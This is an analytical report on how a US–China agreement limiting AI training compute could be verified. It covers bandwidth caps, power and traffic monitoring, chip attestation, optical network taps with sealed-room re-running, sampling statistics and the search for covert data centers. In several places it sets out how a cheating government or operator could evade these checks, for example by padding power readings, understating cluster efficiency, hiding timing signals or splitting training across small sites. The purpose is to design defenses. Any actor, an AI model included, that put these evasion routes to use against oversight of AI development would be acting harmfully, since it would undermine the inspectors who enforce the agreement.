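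Joint training requires sending far more data than answering customers does. If several groups jointly train a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each group has to send about 200 gigabytes after every batch of training data. A group that instead answers customers might produce 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Chatbot services typically send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), so the group needs about 20 megabytes a second. If inspectors cap the link at that rate, one training exchange takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, and a run of 100,000 batches would spend about 32 years on exchanges alone.

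Newer training methods weaken this barrier by letting each group work alone for longer. If the groups exchange results only once every 500 batches, the exchanges take 23 days in total. Inspectors could respond by lowering the cap to 0.4 megabytes a second. The link could still carry the same answers, because a token without its packaging needs only about four bytes, but the exchanges would again take more than three years. Developers could then compress what they exchange. A tight cap would also rule out services that take in images or video, which need much more capacity than text.

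A cap does not restrict training inside a single group. At half their full speed, 128 H100-class chips would take about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. They would take 18 days to reach its post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP and almost 250 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. The method therefore suits a lenient limit much better than a strict one. Developers could also get around the cap with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so capped groups could generate large numbers of them for a few chips elsewhere to use in adjusting the model's weights.

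Scher and Thiergart think operators could install such limits with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The inspectors would need regular physical access, though, to check that nobody had added a cable.

### Reading power and network data

Sensors outside the chips could help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then all wait for each other's results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use during inference follows customer demand, which is less regular. Network traffic differs in a similar way.

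These patterns are fairly easy to read when nobody disguises them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li gave a language model readings of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature, and had it classify jobs as training or inference and by model size. But a government that wanted to cheat could have its chips do pointless calculations during the pauses, or mix training with real customers' requests. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify a state's jobs from power use. They think it could work better if the operator gave inspectors temporary access to its code, because the inspectors could then record what known jobs look like on those machines.

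Power readings may be more useful for checking the operator's records. The operator would log every job and the chip-hours it took, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained hours were enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 97% of them, 216,000 remain, enough for about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at half speed. An operator who hid that much work every month would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three months but would need more than a century to reach 5 × 10²⁶.

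The operator could also hide work by understating the cluster's efficiency. If a job takes 60 hours and the operator logs 80, the chips can spend the other 20 hours on undeclared work, and the power readings will still match the log. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how fast a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems.

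### Chips that report on their own work

An AI chip with suitable security features could supply evidence of what it is running. In remote attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs that fingerprint with the same kind of secret key that location checks use. The rival government or its inspectors check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of software both parties have approved. The approved software could then log every job, or test a model without revealing its weights.

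Nvidia already sells chips with such features under the name Confidential Computing, which hides a customer's data from whoever owns the machine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore see potential for a rapid start on some of the leading chips. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But the key is as much a weakness here as it is in location checks, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

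More secure features would have to go into new chips. Harack and colleagues expect that companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would need to take part, and that the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful part of all compute. A faster route is to add a secure processor beside each existing AI chip, which researchers call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

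### Why neither party would trust the other's monitoring chip

The monitoring processor would raise the same suspicions about its maker as a chip that reports its location. The United States would fear that a Chinese processor was sending false reports, and China would fear that an American one was sending model weights to American intelligence.

The two governments could review the design together, but the finished chip may differ from it. Researchers have changed how a chip behaves by altering its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it, according to Cankaya. An attacker could also swap one piece of silicon for another while packaging the chip. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a software update could not repair such a defect.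 Inspectors would have to destroy an advanced chip to examine its whole structure, so they could not fully examine any chip that goes into service.

Nuclear arms control faced the same difficulty. Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for treaty inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple devices outside the AI chip. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the parties could make them together in an older factory.

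### The Glass Perimeter

Under Cankaya's proposal, each government relies only on processors it made itself, so the two don't need a chip that both trust. Optical parts without electronics determine which processor receives what. Some call the proposal the Glass Perimeter, after the glass fibre between the two sides' equipment. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya says the proposal requires trust only in physics and basic cryptography. He presents the full system as a working draft and invites experts to find flaws in it.

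Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data center that should be running only inference. Inspectors and the operator draw a boundary around a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, so that all data entering or leaving must pass through a few optical fibres. They use guards, cameras and radio sensors to check for any other route. They also install an optical splitter on each fibre. In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that the light divides between them. It has no circuits in which to hide anything, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. The original signal continues to its destination, and the copy goes to an American device called a network tap.

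The tap converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data, and it serves as the data's fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, or find different data with the same hash. The tap hashes the traffic in slices without tracking where one customer's answer ends and the next begins, which keeps its circuits simple enough to inspect.

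The tap sends only the hashes out of the building to the United States. Another splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the tap sent anything else, its output would not match the operator's hashes.

Either side might still try to hide a message in the traffic. A rigged tap could encode secrets in tiny delays between hashes, so Chinese equipment receives the hashes and sends them on with different timing. A dishonest operator could hide results in the parts of an internet packet that can have any value, such as the starting sequence number of a connection. The design by Cankaya and colleagues overwrites these parts with random numbers that the two governments generate together. Each government commits to a number before it learns the other's, so neither can control the result.

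The operator stores the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it. It can also provide a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job. It cannot change this data later without detection, because altered data would not match the hashes that the Americans hold. This could require a lot of storage, since a single fully used link of 100 gigabits per second carries about a million gigabytes a day.

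American officials then pick hashes at random and send them into the data center over a one-way link, so the operator cannot know in advance which hashes it will have to explain. The operator delivers the data behind those hashes, the model's weights and the settings of the original calculation to a sealed room in the same data center. The room holds at least three small computer clusters: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one from a third party.

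Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the job was inference and whether the model was on the approved list. Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either government to trust fully. A small, simple controller therefore gives the chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot simply return it.

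The clusters compare their conclusions, and a signed verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If everything is in order, the verdict needs to contain only the hashes that the Americans asked about. Otherwise it also identifies the hashes of the suspicious data. American officials never see the weights or the customers' messages. A rigged American cluster could still leak a single bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

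Re-running works only if the same calculation gives the same result twice, and on AI chips it often does not. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can matter. A machine that keeps three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and gets 100, but if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. In a language model, such a difference can change one word and then everything after it, and an inspector could not tell whether the cause was rounding or a hidden message. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work among the chips and how many requests they processed together. He has used this information to reproduce the output of Qwen3 4B exactly, but that model is small, with four billion weights.

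The taps make it hard to get the results of a hidden calculation out of the building, though they do not directly reveal the calculation. Cankaya thinks defenders could hold leaks through radio signals or power lines below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a secretly trained model of 200 gigabytes would take about 51 years, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. The system would therefore be much better at keeping a prohibited model inside than at stopping somebody from secretly using one there.

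### What 300 clean checks establish

American officials could check only a tiny share of the traffic, but a small sample can be enough. The formula from the chip count applies to records as well: if a share p of them contains a violation, n random checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that could plausibly escape, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

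p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 random checks find no violations, the violating share is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher share would go undetected in less than 5% of such audits.

The formula does not depend on the data center's size, so 300 checks bound the share of violating records equally well for 1,000 chips and for 100,000. But 1% of a larger data center can do more work. The table applies the rule to 100,000 H100-class chips running at half speed. It assumes that the share of violating records equals the share of chips doing prohibited work.

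| Checks that find nothing | Violating share is below | Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 | 8 days | 11 years |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 | 77 days | 106 years |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 231 days | 317 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 2 years | 1,060 years |

That assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. A chip used for secret training may send nothing across the boundary for weeks. It would then leave few records to sample, so 300 clean checks would be weak evidence that no chip was being used this way. Cankaya would therefore compare the work shown in the records with the work the chips could have done in the same time, as in chip-hour accounting.

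He also suggests memory challenges. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it back by a tight deadline. If the machine responds correctly and on time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the group's solid-state drives would take hours, so the operator would lose some working time.

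The rule also assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the selection, and that every check of a violating record exposes the violation. If a check works only half the time, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n, and inspectors need 600 checks to bring it down to 1%. As with the register, no sample covers chips that the government never declared.

False alarms are another difficulty. Cankaya reasons that even occasional checks should deter a government that wants to stay in the agreement, because it cannot risk being caught even once. He concedes that a mismatch might come from a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, objects that a cheater could hide among such errors and let the verifier get used to ignoring them. If honest faults caused one mismatch in 10,000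 checks and inspectors made 10,000 checks a day, they would see an average of one false alarm a day. A cheater who violated the rules in one record out of 10,000 would raise the average to two alarms a day.

The objection is strongest when software has to judge the purpose of a conversation, such as whether a user was planning a cyberattack. Verifying limits on training mostly requires checking, inside the sealed room, whether a calculation repeats exactly and whether the model is on a list. These checks should produce fewer errors, though nobody has measured the error rate in a large data center.

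### Why training is harder to check than inference

An inference request is easy to isolate because text goes in, text comes out, and a small group of chips can repeat the work. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so the perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to record the links inside it. Those links carry so much data that Cankaya expects inspectors to record only random samples of the light signal. It is still unclear whether passive splitters work reliably at such speeds.

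Re-running also takes more equipment. Developers save a model's state at intervals, so an auditor could start from one saved state and check whether the declared code and data produce the next. If a run uses 100,000 chips and saves its state every hour, a sealed room with 1,000 equally fast chips would need 100 hours to repeat one interval. Cankaya thinks the room could be as small as three server racks, but these would take far longer. The auditor could repeat just a few batches, but that would leave the rest of the interval unchecked. Any rounding difference also carries over into every batch that follows.

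How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under a ban on large training runs, the parties could restrict most declared chips to inference, and inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips did nothing else. Daley's proposal permits large runs after notice, so inspectors would have to confirm that a permitted run was the one the developer had declared. They would face the same problem with the medium-sized runs the MIRI draft allows. Daley's agreement may therefore need more advanced equipment inside the data center, even though it tolerates more error.

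### What exists by late 2026

Engineers have tested several of the parts separately, but nobody appears to have shown the whole system working in a commercial data center. Small companies are doing much of the development. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports how fast ordinary processors and specialised network cards can hash traffic. Amodo is also building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers as a testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures.

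The complete gateway, which would hash the traffic and remove hidden messages, exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The most advanced device of this kind so far removes hidden messages with a reprogrammable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need fixed circuits instead, which are harder to tamper with. Nobody has built that version yet. He wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, 1% would be about $31 million.

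Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, three chips could provide 300 checks a day. If the measured trend held, a model a hundred times larger would need about thirty chips to do as many. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and researchers have not yet made them reproduce how real AI chips round.

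Estimates of how long the rest will take vary. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months of focused work. They expect rules on data-center computing as a whole to become verifiable "within a few years", given a serious effort. Their overview of agreements rates such rules as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, is more optimistic and allows one to two years to develop the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). It also assumes that about ten years remain before computing that nobody can track becomes feasible. Plan A's deal comes in 2029, so the work would have to start in 2027 or 2028 for the tools to be ready.

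Both estimates depend on political support. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to prototype the tools, provide hardware for testing them and build one fully verifiable data center.

If the parties signed before the verification tools were ready, they would have to make up for the missing technology with more access for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think this is often possible. Inspectors could seal idle halls, check the cabling and read power meters almost immediately. Finding out what the remaining chips were doing would depend much more on people, including inspectors stationed inside the AI companies.

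## Finding data centers that were never declared

A country can pass every check at its declared data centers while someone trains a prohibited model in another building. Samples, seals and power meters cover only the chips that a government has opened to inspection, and a government that meant to cheat would have little reason to use those chips. Better monitoring of declared sites also makes hidden ones more attractive. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task that a verification system must complete.

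A shortfall in the chip count gives inspectors a reason to search for undeclared data centers, but doesn't show where they are. To find one, inspectors need evidence from outside the building, such as heat, electricity use and purchases, or a person who knows about it.

### How large a covert site would be

The table assumes H100-class chips running at half speed, 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip.

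| Chips at the site | Power | Price of the chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1.1 MW | $24 million | 30 days | 41 years |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | $160 million | 4.6 days | 6.3 years |
| 20,000 | 28 MW | $625 million | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $3.1 billion | 5.6 hours | 116 days |

A 1.1-megawatt site uses about as much power as a large office building, while 140 megawatts would supply a city of more than 100,000 homes. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, takes about 780 megawatt-hours, roughly what 75 American households use in a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much as 37,000 households do in a year. Searchers therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing from outside that a lenient limit has been broken, but a poor chance if the limit is strict.

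### Satellite and infrared images

Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, which is enough to identify specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A large data center also needs a substation and heavy power lines, and usually takes a year or more to build. Analysts with regular satellite images of a country could well notice a 140-megawatt site before it opens. They would be much less likely to notice 5,000 chips in an existing factory, where the only visible change might be some extra cooling equipment.

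Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which is difficult to mask. Even a small site may be warm enough to show up. Public thermal images from the Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, and seven megawatts spread over one pixel is 700 watts per square metre, not far below strong midday sun. But foundries and bakeries are warm too, so an infrared image is better evidence that a building is in use than of what it is used for. Cooling towers also carry much of the heat away in moist air, and an operator could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water.

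Baker and colleagues rate satellite images lower, as a supplement to more robust methods. That rating seems right for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if a violator needs tens of thousands of chips, satellite images could be among the most useful tools.

Arms control offers some precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Analysts at the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to find new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, though they already knew where to look. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could copy the START nuclear treaties by having each side share data and promise not to interfere with the other's observation.

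Public counts give some idea of how many data centers outsiders can find when owners make little effort to hide them, but they don't show how many the analysts missed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* says Epoch AI tracked 96 of the largest AI sites in November 2026, with 76 operating and 20 under construction. For China, a report presented by the intelligence company Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024, according to George Washington University.

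Once the parties had a register of declared data centers, they could measure how well analysts find such sites. They could ask analysts to search one province without seeing the register, then check how many of the declared sites there the analysts had found. The result would still overstate how well analysts find covert sites, since the operators of declared sites have no reason to hide them.

### Electricity use

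Analysts can estimate how much computing a site does from how much electricity it receives. At the rates in the table, 140 megawatts for 30 days is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring activity on the grid with special devices or obtaining grid data through espionage, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Economists have similarly used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to suggest that the growth figures were exaggerated.

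Good grid data could reveal a new 140-megawatt load within days. A 7-megawatt load would look like an ordinary factory, so analysts would need some other reason to examine it. A violator could also put the chips inside a power plant, so that their electricity never crosses the public grid. In the Plan A scenario, China attempts a covert project under a hydroelectric dam. To detect such a project from energy data, analysts would have to compare the water or fuel that goes into a plant with the electricity that comes out.

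### Purchases, customs records and banks

The operator of a data center has to buy transformers, generators, chillers and network switches as well as chips, often months before opening. In the United States, some of this equipment appears in local planning files. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* advises residents to look for very large plots, nearby transmission lines, new substations and backup generators, because companies often use codenames and vague categories such as "light industrial". The public first associated Project Sail, a nine-building campus planned in Georgia, with a different company from the one now developing it. Because ordinary commercial projects use codenames too, a codename is weak evidence of a treaty violation. Chinese analysts can read the American files, but American analysts have no records as open for China, least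 of all for military buildings.

Customs records could reveal a surge in chip imports beyond what a region's declared sites need. Governments already track other sensitive goods across borders. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks defence exports before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

But evidence from trade records often comes late. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits, and IFP reports that the US government learned of the purchases only afterward. By the end of 2025, investigators and journalists had documented fewer than half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. The estimated total is comparable to all the compute that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Import records also omit the chips that China makes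 itself.

Banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and Wasil and colleagues describe one report in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The $24 million for 780 chips would stand out for a shell company, but a state could easily hide it in a military budget, and Chinese banks report to Chinese authorities. Financial records are therefore much more useful for detecting a company's violation than a state-backed one. Neither they nor customs data can reveal chips that a government set aside before the agreement began.

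### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

An intelligence agency can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants without the other government's permission. A well-placed informant could reveal a site of any size, perhaps before construction starts. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such work is, and that third parties have difficulty verifying what an agency claims to have found. A government might also know about a site for months but be unable to prove it without exposing its informant.

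Engineers, contractors and local residents can reveal violations that leave hardly any physical trace. Wasil and colleagues recommend giving whistleblowers secure reporting channels, legal protection and financial rewards. They cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million after the company settled for $415 million.

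A government could physically or digitally prevent its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews. Interviewers could ask several engineers separately about the same project and look for inconsistencies, or ask where a skilled colleague has gone. Each interview takes a day, but it may take many to get an answer. Plan A expects reliable lie detection to strengthen such interviews during the 2030s. Baker and colleagues also mention this possibility, but warn that governments could abuse the technology.

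Experts disagree about how much to expect from these methods. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that both are fairly simple to set up, but argue that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A calculation shows how much this matters. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

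1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If 30 people know about a secret data center and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 26%. If careful selection and threats cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance is 18% even with 200 people. A government can reduce both the number of people who know and each person's chance of revealing the site by choosing a small, loyal team.

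### Whether insiders would speak up in both countries

The American reward system could probably work in either country when a company commits the violation, since the government itself wants to know. An employee would report the employer to officials at home and could expect their protection. Even this is not assured, because Baker and colleagues cite a case in which an American AI company allegedly suppressed whistleblowers.

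Reporting a state-backed violation demands much more of an insider, who would have to expose a secret national project to a rival power or an international body. Both countries punish such disclosures severely. The United States charged Edward Snowden under its Espionage Act after he revealed secret surveillance programmes in 2013. But he could give his material to newspapers that were free to publish it, and American insiders can also approach members of Congress. A Chinese insider has no independent press or opposition legislator to approach, and in 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. Many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked abroad and know people there whom they could tell, though the security services could keep such researchers off a secret project.

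Whistleblowing on the state therefore seems likelier in the United States, which would make silence there more informative. Suppose that each government initially sees a 20% chance that the other has a covert site. If an American insider would reveal such a site with probability 60%, a year of silence should lower China's estimate to about 9%:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09

If an insider in China has only a 10% chance of reporting a hidden data center, the same lack of reports lowers the American estimate that one exists only to 18%. These inputs are illustrative, but Washington would have reason to ask for more interviews and inspections than Beijing needs, and Beijing might see that as a demand for unequal treatment. The agreement could oblige both governments to let people speak to inspectors alone and then leave the country with their families, but insiders would have to trust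 that promise before coming forward.

### Following up a suspicion

Most of these sources only raise suspicions, and inspectors have to visit the building to settle them. A challenge inspection could do this within days if the host government admits the inspectors, though governments have been reluctant to request such visits under existing treaties. Delaying the inspectors helps the host less at a large site, because the supporting equipment is harder to remove than the chips. A crew could remove 5,000 H100s, which fill about 625 standard servers, fairly quickly, but the power connections and cooling plant would remain, and the host would have to explain them.

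Inspectors could easily have more leads than they could follow up. If a country had 20,000 buildings with enough power for a small AI site, and an image-analysis program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have about 200 false leads, perhaps for a single covert site. Each wasted visit would expose an innocent company's premises to a foreign government and make the next inspection request harder to justify.

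Inspectors could reduce the number of false leads by acting only when two methods flag the same building. If the methods err independently, about two false leads remain. But if each method has only a 30% chance of flagging a real covert site, both will flag it only 9% of the time.

### How far six layers reinforce one another

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent:

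- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that intercept the data exchanged between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence activities

They argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, and that several would reinforce each other. If each layer has a 30% chance of detecting a violation and the layers are fully independent, they all miss it with probability 0.7⁶. The combined chance of detection is then

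1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

At the other extreme, all six succeed or fail for the same reason, and the combined chance stays at 30%.

The real chance of detecting a covert site is probably well below 88%. A tap or power meter detects nothing in a building where nobody has installed one, and a chip with no outside connection cannot report. The three technical layers would help mainly by making it harder to remove chips from declared sites unnoticed. This leaves whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which together would detect 66% of covert sites if they were independent. But all three depend partly on the same people, so a government can weaken them all by keeping the project small and its staff loyal. The technical layers also share weaknesses. For example, taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both.

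Differences between violators have a similar effect. Suppose half the violators are careless and half are careful, and each layer catches a careless violator 55% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. The average is still 30%. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

| Number of layers | Fully independent | Half the violators careful | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
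| 3 | 66% | 53% | 30% |
| 6 | 88% | 63% | 30% |

In the middle column, six layers catch almost every careless violator but only 26% of the careful ones. A company that hides a cluster from its own government may well be careless, but an international agreement has to worry most about a government with its own security service, which would probably be careful. Extra layers still help, but a new layer adds most when it fails for different reasons from the others. Infrared images, for instance, don't depend on anyone's loyalty, so they might add more to a system built on interviews than a second interview programme would.

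### Many small sites and better algorithms

A violator could also avoid building anything large. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centers or large amounts of cloud computing. He argued that distributed training breaks this assumption, because developers could build powerful systems with loose federations of computers (Clark, 2025). He was discussing Google DeepMind research that made such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient.

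The improvement makes ordinary connections more useful. The 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, so 100,000 exchanges would take about six months. With a hundredth of the data, they would take less than two days. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators towards distributed training, and that groups of about 5,000 chips could together complete a large run. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

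Twenty sites of 5,000 chips have as much raw computing power as one site of 100,000, but each draws only 7 megawatts. Splitting the project has a cost for the violator, because inspectors need to find only one of the sites to discover that something is wrong. If they would find the single large site with probability 90%, splitting it into twenty helps only if the chance of finding each small one is below about 11%:

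1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

The chance of finding a small site in an ordinary industrial building may be far lower than that. If it is 1% for each site, the chance of finding at least one of the twenty is 18%. More sites also mean more staff, more purchases and regular traffic between them, and a search of one could lead inspectors to the rest. Distributed training therefore reduces the usefulness of satellite images and power data the most, and leaves more evidence for intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find.

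As algorithms become more efficient, a covert project needs fewer chips and less power, which makes it harder to find. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needs 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts today would need about 3,700 chips and 5 megawatts in three years. More efficient chips would reduce the power further. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A therefore relies mainly on additional compute to make its permitted models more capable, since a covert project could copy a better algorithm but not a data center.

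### Plan A's estimate of what could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates in its supplement on covert projects that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most of these are in data centers too large to hide and sales records lead to the rest. In a summary of Plan A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

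Smuggling provides a rough check on the Plan A range. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China made up 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, twice the top of the range. But in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the same chips would be only 0.3% of the total. The range is therefore plausible if smuggling grows more slowly than the world's stock of compute.

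In the scenario, China's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. This is tolerable under Plan A because the open projects have around 200 times as much compute for research. Alexander reports a calculation that a hidden project with even 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under the MIRI draft, no open project would be advancing quickly, and 500,000 hidden chips could be by far the most powerful training cluster in use.

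A slow project also gives the other side longer to find it. If inspectors had a 30% chance of detecting a site each year, they would have a 97% chance of detecting it within ten years but less than a 9% chance within three months. The ten-year figure is probably too high, since a site that has gone unnoticed for five years is likely to be better hidden than most.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win, and concludes that China would do better not to try. A reader of its blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by joining the deal and cheating even if the covert project never won. Alexander's account lends this some support, because it describes China as currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But China could have that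 tie without cheating, and a covert project would put the tie at risk. Whether cheating would benefit China would then depend less on the project's chance of winning than on what China expected to lose if the United States found it.

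## Why a government's inspection of its own companies is doubted

The covert project in Plan A belongs to the Chinese government, but a company could also hide chips without its government's knowledge. Who hides the chips matters when choosing an inspector, because a government that would gladly shut down a company's secret cluster may want to protect its own.

In the least intrusive arrangement, a data center's operator counts its own chips, logs its own training runs and sends the figures to a regulator, who accepts them without checking. Under self-inspection, the regulator sends officials to check the figures on site, so the other party no longer has to trust the company, but it still has to trust the company's government. Outside inspection removes that need as well, because the inspectors work for the other party or for an international inspectorate.

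### Company violations and state-backed violations

Self-inspection can work well when a company breaks the rules without its government's involvement. Suppose a cloud company in Texas keeps 800 H100s off the American register and spends about a month training a model up to the MIRI draft's ceiling. The company breaks American law and exposes its government to an accusation from Beijing. American inspectors want to find the chips, and they can search the premises, demand invoices and question the staff.

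If a US defence agency asked an American company to build a cluster that violated the agreement, the American inspectors would answer to the same president as the agency. Their superiors could tell them to skip the building or leave it out of the report to Beijing. More competent inspectors would give Washington better information, but their superiors could still withhold it from China. A clean report is therefore weak evidence against a state-backed violation.

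A company's violation can also become a state-backed one. US inspectors might discover that a company acting alone has trained a model six months ahead of anything in China. The government could destroy the model and report the breach, or it could keep the model and say nothing, which would make the violation state-backed. An official could also hint to a company that nobody will inspect a certain warehouse, and later deny knowing about any violation there. As an outsider, Beijing would have trouble telling these cases apart.

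### Reasons to doubt a clean report

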